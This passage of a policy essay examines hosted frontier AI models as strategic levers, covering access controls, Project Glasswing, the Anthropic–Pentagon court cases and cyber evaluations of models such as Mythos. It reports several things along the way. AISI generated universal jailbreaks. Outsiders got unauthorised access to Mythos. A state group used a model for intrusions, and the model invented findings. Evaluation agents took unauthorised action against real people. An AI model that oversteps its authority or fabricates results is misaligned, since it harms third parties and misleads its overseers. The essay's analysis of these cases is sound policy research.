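None of these limits is permanent, and supporters of the replacement view have good replies.

A model can do more than hand over a document. A Soviet engineer with Fuchs's description could not ask it why a casting had cracked, whereas a model can ask what the crack looks like, suggest causes and respond to the next attempt. Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, and a patient adviser could convey much of that in conversation. Manual and visual skills are harder to convey this way, and one laboratory trial has tested how much of them novices can pick up.

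Equipment can also reduce the skill that a procedure requires. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into machines, and now a user needs only to learn to operate the machine. Automated laboratories could do the same for other procedures, and a model could then run those laboratories over a network.

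Both changes would raise s, the share of the work a model can speed up. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the maximum overall speedup from five times to 20 times. This is already happening in software. In the GitHub study, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while all three generations together raised them by 30%. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its agents by also automating much of its review.

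That solution depends on how good the automated reviewers are. A firm can accept the risk that they miss a faulty button if its customers will report it. The risk is much harder to accept in a project where a mistake stays hidden until an expensive physical test. The sceptics' figures may therefore become outdated quickly in software but hold up for longer in work that requires materials and test sites.

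### Whether capable organisations gain most

Some users, such as state programmes, already have the complements, and this is the reply that matters most for policy. If novices gain little because they lack the complements, these users should be able to turn more of a model's ability into results. Schneier and Lie (2026) made this point about the first Mythos model in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They expected it to be weakest on unfamiliar software such as industrial control systems, but warned that it "may succeed for whoever brings the expertise".

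Yet a state programme that would have succeeded anyway can gain only time and volume. In the 50-week example, it would finish 36 weeks early.

The company in He and colleagues' study is a useful check on such numbers. It had experienced engineers, established tests and no budget limit, and after months of practice it gained about one and a half times on the preferred estimate. The gain was much smaller on its older software. Many government systems are old, and a secret programme can't reorganise as freely as a software firm, so having the complements to a model, such as skilled staff and established tests, doesn't guarantee a large gain.

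The concern therefore shifts from novices to more capable actors, but not only to the largest states. A small skilled group mainly lacks labour, so it may gain the most relative to what it already has, provided that it can obtain the equipment its project needs. It also has fewer old systems and procedures to change. A large state is likely to gain less in relative terms, but it can apply even a modest speed-up across many projects at once.

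A faster state programme would also leave other governments less time to respond. Dennis values the slow acquisition of tacit knowledge partly because it gives analysts and policymakers time to notice a weapons programme and decide how to respond. If a model shortened such a programme by a year, they would have a year less to do this, even if the programme would eventually have succeeded without the model.

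## The case for and against access as a strategic lever

If a hosted model can shorten a rival's weapons programme by a year, or a defender's search for security flaws by weeks, then whoever controls access to it has some power over both. The United States first used export law to exercise that power in June 2026, when its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving two models to foreigners.

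The case for using access as a strategic lever begins with how few suppliers there are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. Almost every other country uses such models through APIs and cloud services, and so needs a foreign provider's cooperation for every request.

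### Cutting off and watching

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, take their framework from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman argued that a state with authority over the hubs of a global economic network can use them to cut an adversary off, which they called the chokepoint effect, or to monitor what passes through, the panopticon effect. One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian-based system banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

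Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits this pattern, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They treat the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. The order did take effect quickly. Anthropic received the letter on the evening of 12 June and had disabled both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

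They cover the panopticon in less detail, but one of their cases illustrates it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see the attacks because the model ran on its service. The drawback of cutting off a hostile user is that the provider can no longer watch what that user does next.

The comparison with SWIFT is also weakened because AI developers are often easier to replace. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to thousands of other banks, but a company that leaves one AI developer can often get similar service from another by changing the address its software calls and adjusting some instructions. A hosted model is a chokepoint only while the alternatives are clearly worse or the same government controls them too.

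### Where a government can intervene

A government can try to control the chips that train and run models, the weights, access to a running model, or particular outputs.

| Control on | What the target loses | How fast it bites | Is it reversible? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware to train and run models | Months or years, because buyers keep the chips they have | For future sales, but not for chips already delivered | Export officials, customs and chipmakers |
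| Weights | The model itself | At once, if no copy has left | Not after a leak | The developer's security staff, backed by export law |
| Access | Use of a running model | Hours | Yes | The provider, by its own choice or under orders |
| Individual outputs | Particular answers, such as a working exploit | Seconds | A refusal is, but an answer already sent is not | The provider's classifiers and reviewers |

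Access controls are fast, and a government can undo a mistake by restoring the service. But they depend on slower controls, such as those on chips, because a country that loses access will look for a substitute, and it will find one sooner if it can buy enough chips to train or run another model. Controls on outputs are the most precise because they block only dangerous answers, but the provider must be able to recognise those answers.

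Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) sets out the case for relying on access. The provider and Washington can keep changing what a hosted model does, who may use it and whether it works at all, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it. The article predicts that the United States will offer different countries different versions of the same systems, with the most capable ones delayed, limited or withheld. It recommends selling widely below the frontier because foreign customers help pay for the next generation of models and get used to American standards. It concedes that the leverage lasts only while the gap in capability is large and allies find the terms credible.

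### Denial, bargaining and a head start

People who favour access controls have at least three aims, and the rules that serve one can damage another.

A government can deny a model to adversaries only if the provider can recognise them behind false names, they have no comparable alternative, and the denial lasts as long as the danger does. It can fail if even one company friendly to the adversaries resells its access to them.

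Bargaining with allies works differently, because the intention is for the ally to have the model and value it. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. That deal was largely about chips and data centres, so it is only indirect evidence that access to models would secure similar concessions.

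The bargaining strategy also has a weakness: the threat to withdraw access gives Washington leverage, but an ally that takes the threat seriously will avoid becoming dependent. The Chicago Policy Review article proposes telling allies in advance what level of capability they will get, when Washington may restrict it and what protection they have against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on. These guarantees would make dependence more acceptable but weaken the threat, which is presumably why the article reserves revocation for emergencies.

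Access controls have to achieve much less if their purpose is to give defenders a head start. Defenders need the model only long enough before attackers get it to fix the flaws they find with it. The provider can then release it to everyone.

### Defenders first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, named this last idea "differential access" in a 2025 paper, *Asymmetry by Design*. The argument is that an attacker and a defender with the same model will tend to discover the same flaws. If the defender finds and repairs them first, the attacker will find fewer, and the repairs will last after the head start ends. Woodward and Rogoyski would build this into any future restriction, so that allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders kept their access when other customers lost it.

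The largest trial so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. This is tiered access, in which vetted users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. About 50 organisations had access in April 2026. The core group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. Anthropic added 150 more by early June, bringing the total to roughly 200 in 15 countries.

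By 22 May, members had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but software maintainers had patched only 14% of them. Specialists check each discovery before reporting it, which takes time.

A rough calculation can help estimate how long a head start would have to be. If those repairs took seven weeks and maintainers keep fixing the same fraction of the remaining flaws each week, about a third would still be open after a year and a tenth after two. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, a Substack post from the spring, thought freely downloadable models might need one to two years to match Mythos. On those figures, the head start would be worth having, but many known flaws would still be unrepaired when it ended. The calculation underestimates the pace of repair, since members had found some of the 10,000 flaws only recently. It also overestimates the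 protection from repairs, because a patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn where to look from a published patch.

Organisations outside the programme get some of the benefit. When a member repairs the Linux kernel or a web browser, anyone who installs the update is safer. A hospital or ministry that runs old custom software gets no benefit unless someone uses the model on that software. foxphilip complained that no European company or government was a known member at the time, and urged middle powers to bargain for access. The June expansion partly addressed this complaint, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly among the new members.

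Each new member also adds a way for the model to reach the wrong people. If, for illustration, every organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Something similar happened early on, when a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission in April, as Bloomberg reported and The Next Web repeats. A leaked login is much less serious than leaked weights, though, because the provider can close the account.

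Most of what the public knows about Glasswing's results comes from Anthropic, and The Next Web notes that no one has published an independent audit. There is outside evidence of the model's ability, though not of the 10,000 flaws. foxphilip says the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

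OpenAI plans to open GPT-6 Cyber to everyone it approves for its top security tier. This is more like a licence, which anyone can apply for, than a list of chosen partners. A published standard for approval would address part of foxphilip's complaint about exclusion, if foreign applicants could meet it.

### Why the lever may not hold

R Street objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the buyer to check where it is stored and how it is used. But an API customer registers with an email address, can hide its location behind a VPN and can forward the replies to anyone.

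This objection is stronger against selective denial than against control in general. The chips that run an American model are in buildings whose owners must obey the law, and Anthropic easily turned two models off everywhere, but it had no quick way to shut out foreigners while still serving Americans. Control over access therefore gives a government a powerful way to stop all use of a model, but keeping the model from a particular enemy depends on identity checks.

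The other main objection is that coercion drives customers away. R Street called the June order an effective advertisement for other countries to build their own AI or find other partners. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that coercion encourages countries to leave and that repeated coercion speeds this up, but they doubt how far most countries can go.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, while better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. On those trends, training last year's best model cost about 2.8 times as much as matching it does today, and training this year's best costs 2.4 times as much as last year's did. A country content to stay a year behind would therefore pay about 15% of what the leader pays. This figure leaves out failed experiments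 and unpublished know-how, so the real share is probably higher. Still, the difference in cost explains why Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always build last year's model but will struggle to build this year's.

The countries that have spent the most on AI are still not independent. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion since early 2024 and still uses American chips. In an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

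Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a cheaper way to reduce dependence on American models. For tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million, a government could store the weights of a good open model and run it on its own machines for sensitive work. It would keep using American models where they were better, and a cut-off would then weaken its services without stopping them. If many governments did this, Washington would keep most of its customers but lose much of its power to coerce them. This protection is limited, because many of the best open models are Chinese and Beijing could restrict future versions.

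Woodward and Rogoyski answer the charge that access controls are futile by arguing that even a restriction that fails will take time to fail, and that a country shut out for a year while models improve quickly suffers real harm in that year. This is a fair answer for dependent countries, but a weaker one for the controlling government, which has to weigh a year of advantage against customers who may not come back. The article is also a draft published without peer review, and it generalises from one episode, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge.

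### Cryptography and satellites

Critics of access controls often point to American encryption policy in the 1990s. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so companies sold foreigners "export-grade" versions with shorter keys that were easier to break. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code and industry lobbied against the rules, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski report the usual lesson, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy for almost nothing. Chicago Policy Review now applies the phrase "export-grade" to AI.

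The lesson applies well to open-weight models but badly to hosted ones. Someone who obtained an encryption program could use all of its abilities permanently on an ordinary computer, whereas a customer of a hosted model gets only its replies and must go back to the provider for more. A competent programmer could also write strong encryption from a published paper, but a team that knows exactly how to train a frontier model still needs the chips. The analogy becomes more relevant to hosted models if a customer can train a good substitute on the replies, which is called distillation.

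But knowledge leaked in both cases. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI researchers can move to whichever country offers the best pay and computers, and that access controls don't stop them.

Satellite navigation is a closer match, since GPS is a continuing service that one government controls. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise that Europe did this even after decades of alliance with the United States, because no assurance was ever fully credible. Europe also funded Galileo because it wanted its own satellite industry.

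GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so the United States could not see who was using the signal or refuse one user while serving another nearby. An AI provider can see who its users are and refuse them individually. This makes access to AI easier to use as a lever than access to GPS, but it also gives allies more reason to worry about it.

An AI equivalent of Galileo would also be harder to keep current. A satellite system that gives a position to within a few metres is still useful 20 years later, and its owner mainly has to maintain it. A frontier model may be unremarkable within two years, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. Even Galileo did not begin service until 2016, and Europeans relied on GPS in the meantime. On the other hand, a country that loses access to a hosted model today can immediately switch to an open-weight one if it has the hardware, whereas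 nobody could download a free substitute for GPS in 2000.

### Whose lever it is

The US government doesn't run any of these models, so it can control access only through the companies that do. Chicago Policy Review reports that OpenAI limited the early release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. But a company can also refuse, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon that has since reached two federal courts.

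The customer in this case was the Pentagon, which since March 2025 had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out facts that neither side disputes. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers did not have AI surveillance in mind when they wrote existing law.

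On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier as a possible source of sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

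Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the department made its designations under two separate statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March.

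Anthropic won the California case. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and an appeal against that injunction reached the Ninth Circuit in April (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August she permanently blocked both the designation under the first statute and the order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute also requires a risk that "an adversary" will commit sabotage or subversion, which did not describe a supplier enforcing its contract. Lin refused to suspend her ruling even for seven days, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.

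Anthropic lost the other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that keeping judges from managing the supply of military AI during a conflict mattered more than sparing one company financial harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

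The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the wording of the second statute made a large difference. The statute covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

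For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't make those contractors avoid Anthropic in the rest of their business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

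The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic had over its product. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, could not see how the department used it, and could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. Anthropic therefore lacked both the chokepoint and the panopticon that a provider normally has over API customers. The appeals court focused on Anthropic's influence before delivery, and worried that a defence system built on Claude might fail to act because of how Anthropic had trained the model. Both views can be right, since a developer that can't reach a delivered model has still shaped its behaviour, and the customer needs the developer for the next version.

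Even so, Anthropic had little leverage, because the Pentagon could go elsewhere. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors. By 1 May, Harris and Cho report, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. In June the department's chief technology officer said that it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic could also afford to lose the Pentagon's business, because the agreement was worth at most $200 million and the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. A foreign government that loses access to Claude can also turn to another American developer, but the US government can send that developer the same letter.

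## How much vulnerability research and intrusion a remote user can buy

The best evidence that a hosted model can do an organisation's work comes from cybersecurity, where nearly all the work happens on a computer and success is often easy to confirm.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner has forbidden. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An intrusion is an operation in which an attacker gets into an organisation's network, moves from machine to machine and steals or damages something. Models have improved at finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and carrying out intrusions, but at different rates.

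### What Anthropic found in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account. Anthropic published it when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. In about a month of tests, the model found thousands of vulnerabilities it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In almost every case, an agent received a program and a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, then worked without human help.

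The search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. It turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the fair price is the cost of the whole search. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500 before anyone checked it. The whole search cost roughly what an American employer pays for a month of an experienced security researcher's work.

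The change was larger for exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer on their own.

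Another of Anthropic's tests measured both finding flaws and exploiting them. It started each model at about 7,000 points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash the model could cause. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, against 595 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, Mythos Preview was a little over twice as good as the older models at finding flaws. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while neither older model took complete control of any.

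It failed at some harder tasks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. Its only working exploits there needed an existing account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers from one another, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to run code on someone else's machine, left it overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. The report does not give the number of engineers who tried this or how often it failed. The engineers worked at an AI company and could tell whether a program did what it was supposed to do, so they were more like a skilled group that lacks one speciality than like novices.

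### Who has to check the results

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs, and all the bugs were real. No equivalent tool can confirm logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

People still review what the model finds. Anthropic hired professional contractors to validate each report before it went to the software's maintainers. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. That is a good record, but checking it took skilled reviewers, and a customer without them would have to hire some or trust the model.

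Attackers have less checking to do than defenders. In the formula for the cost of a confirmed result, (c + v) / p, the checking cost v is close to zero for an attacker, because running an exploit shows whether it works. A defender has to establish how serious the flaw is, tell the maintainer, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. A fall in the price of finding flaws therefore reduces most of an attacker's costs but only part of a defender's.

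### How much of this was new

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

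The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply at that time, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing members. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

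The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over its heavily audited code before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview would have.

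According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE gave the models the relevant code, so they did not have to find it in a large program that is mostly sound. A model that flagged every passage as suspicious would also do well on such a test.

AISLE's supporters could reply that a simple program can feed code to a cheap model one passage at a time. That would work if the model raised few false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages and one real flaw, and that examining each alarm takes $100 worth of an expert's time. A model that wrongly flags 5% of sound passages would produce about 500 false alarms, which would cost $50,000 to clear. One that wrongly flags 0.1% would produce about ten, which would cost $1,000. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding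 vulnerabilities probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, partly because it can write an exploit to test a suspected flaw.

A customer who lost access to Mythos Preview and fell back on an older model would therefore keep much of their ability to find flaws but lose much more of their ability to exploit them. That suits a policy of favouring defenders, who need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them.

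### A simulated attack on a company

Writing an exploit is only one part of an intrusion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the rest with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them.

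Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI then tested a newer version of it, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test that included the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

| Published in 2026 | Model | Result |
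|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 steps, no complete attack |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Average of 22 steps, complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts |
| July | The most capable American models | Average of 28.5 steps |

Ten attempts are too few to separate these models precisely. A model that succeeds half the time would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time, and six or more about 38% of the time, so luck could explain some of the rise from three to six. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed two of ten in an earlier round. There is firmer evidence of progress in another simulation, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system.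 The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

An attempt is cheap. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces advice to defenders that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, worked on together in March, before the Mythos results. The tests behind that advice covered seven models released over 18 months. According to a secondary summary in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, the best of them, Opus 4.6, completed 15.6 steps on average at about £65 an attempt, a sixfold improvement over that period. AISI's own later figure, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is similar, at roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens.

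Mythos Preview may well cost more to run. If a run cost five times as much, or $425, and six in ten succeeded, a complete attack would cost about $710. An expert charging $100 an hour for 20 hours would cost $2,000. The saving is moderate, and a customer who wants many attacks at once gains more from not having to find and manage that many experts than from the lower price.

Customers can also get better results by spending more on each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the computation spent on an attempt added a roughly constant amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau within the budgets tested. A rich customer and a poor one may therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model.

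The simulation is easier than a real attack because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody had given it a way in. The calculated cost of $710 per success is also less reliable for a real attack. A customer can retry after a failure in the simulation, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

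Newer models have not yet overcome this difficulty. The security company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

### The tested model and the one on sale

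These results come from tests with safeguards switched off, so they do not describe what an ordinary customer can buy. AISI disables the provider's cyber classifiers because it wants to know the most that a model can do, and it acknowledges that providers do not offer frontier models to the public this way. In the joint test in July, the institutes also disabled safeguards that are active in the public versions of the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

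In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 at different levels of customer vetting, the model completed none of 50 attempts for an ordinary customer and 34 for one approved to simulate attacks. AISI's scores are therefore a fair guide to what an approved customer can get, but not to what anyone else can get by asking openly.

Attackers try to get around safeguards rather than asking openly. In February, AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whatever the request, and said that it worked against the best-defended systems. Providers have updated their safeguards since then, and a working jailbreak may soon fail or get the attacker's account closed. The capability a determined attacker can buy therefore lies somewhere between Anthropic's figures of zero and 34, but no published test shows where.

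With the unrestricted version, the agent may do things its user never asked for. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left there. An intelligence service that rented such a model would run the same risk, and in a covert operation an agent that draws attention to itself could be worse than one that fails.

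### A state group that used the ordinary service

In one well-documented case, a Chinese state group used a commercial Anthropic product to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, detected the attacks in September 2025 and disclosed them that November. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

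Few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented findings, including login details that did not work, so the group's operators had to check what it reported. For this kind of work, v in the cost formula is well above zero even for an attacker, because operators can't test a claim to have found an important document by running it, as they can with an exploit.

Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% is a limited guide to speed. If it were a share of working time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to between five and ten times even with an instantaneous model, and time spent checking false findings would reduce it further. The estimate also covers only the work Anthropic could see, which excludes how the group picked its targets and what it did with stolen data.

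Even so, the case is strong evidence that an API can replace some of the staff in an intrusion team. The group already had experts, and it used the model to attack more organisations at once than they could have handled by hand. The product it used was released months before Mythos Preview. But the group also lost secrecy by using the API, since Anthropic closed its accounts and published a report on the campaign.

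### Known weaknesses and slow repairs

Security practitioners often object that discoveries like the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw have little to do with ordinary intrusions. Most attackers use stolen passwords or known vulnerabilities that many victims have not patched. An attacker who can get in that way gains nothing from a new exploit.

The NCSC took a similar view in a forecast that predates Mythos. The agency expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. It thought that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. More recently, when Britain announced a national defence programme called Cyber Shield, the agency said it had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber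 Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

Carlini and colleagues accept that known vulnerabilities cause a large share of the harm, but they argue that models make these more dangerous too. Until now, a skilled researcher has needed days or weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model classified 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This is a good reply to the practitioners because it shows that a model can help with the attacks they say matter most.

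It also makes slow repairs more dangerous. When Anthropic published its results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, and patching of the Glasswing members' discoveries was still slow in late May. Epoch AI expects that, if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

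How much a model adds to an attacker's chances depends heavily on how well the target is maintained. Suppose an organisation runs 20 programs, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a known, unrepaired flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one does is 88%, so new vulnerabilities can add at most 12 percentage points to the attacker's chances. If careful maintenance reduces the chance for each program to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%, and new vulnerabilities could add up to 82 percentage points.

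An attacker who will accept any victim can therefore manage without the best hosted model, and losing access to it would be only a minor inconvenience. The model is much more useful to a state that wants to break into a particular well-run ministry or bank. Such targets also have monitoring and staff who respond to alarms. AISI's simulations have neither, so the published results are least informative about attacks of this kind.

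## Whether models can carry out open-ended research

Most research doesn't start with a well-defined task or have a test of success as clear as a working exploit or a software test suite. A research organisation has to choose questions worth funding, judge whether the answers are right, and keep a line of work going for years.

Mathematics is a good place to look for these abilities in a model, because a proof needs no laboratory.

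### A price for open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 at public API prices and 72 hours of working time.

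Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Astra spent $465 on the two problems it solved, and the budget limited it to $300 on each of the other 66. The whole run therefore cost at most $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution. Because a program checks the proofs, this is close to the full cost of a confirmed result once someone has stated the problem correctly in Lean. That is low for a result that Bloom thinks would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

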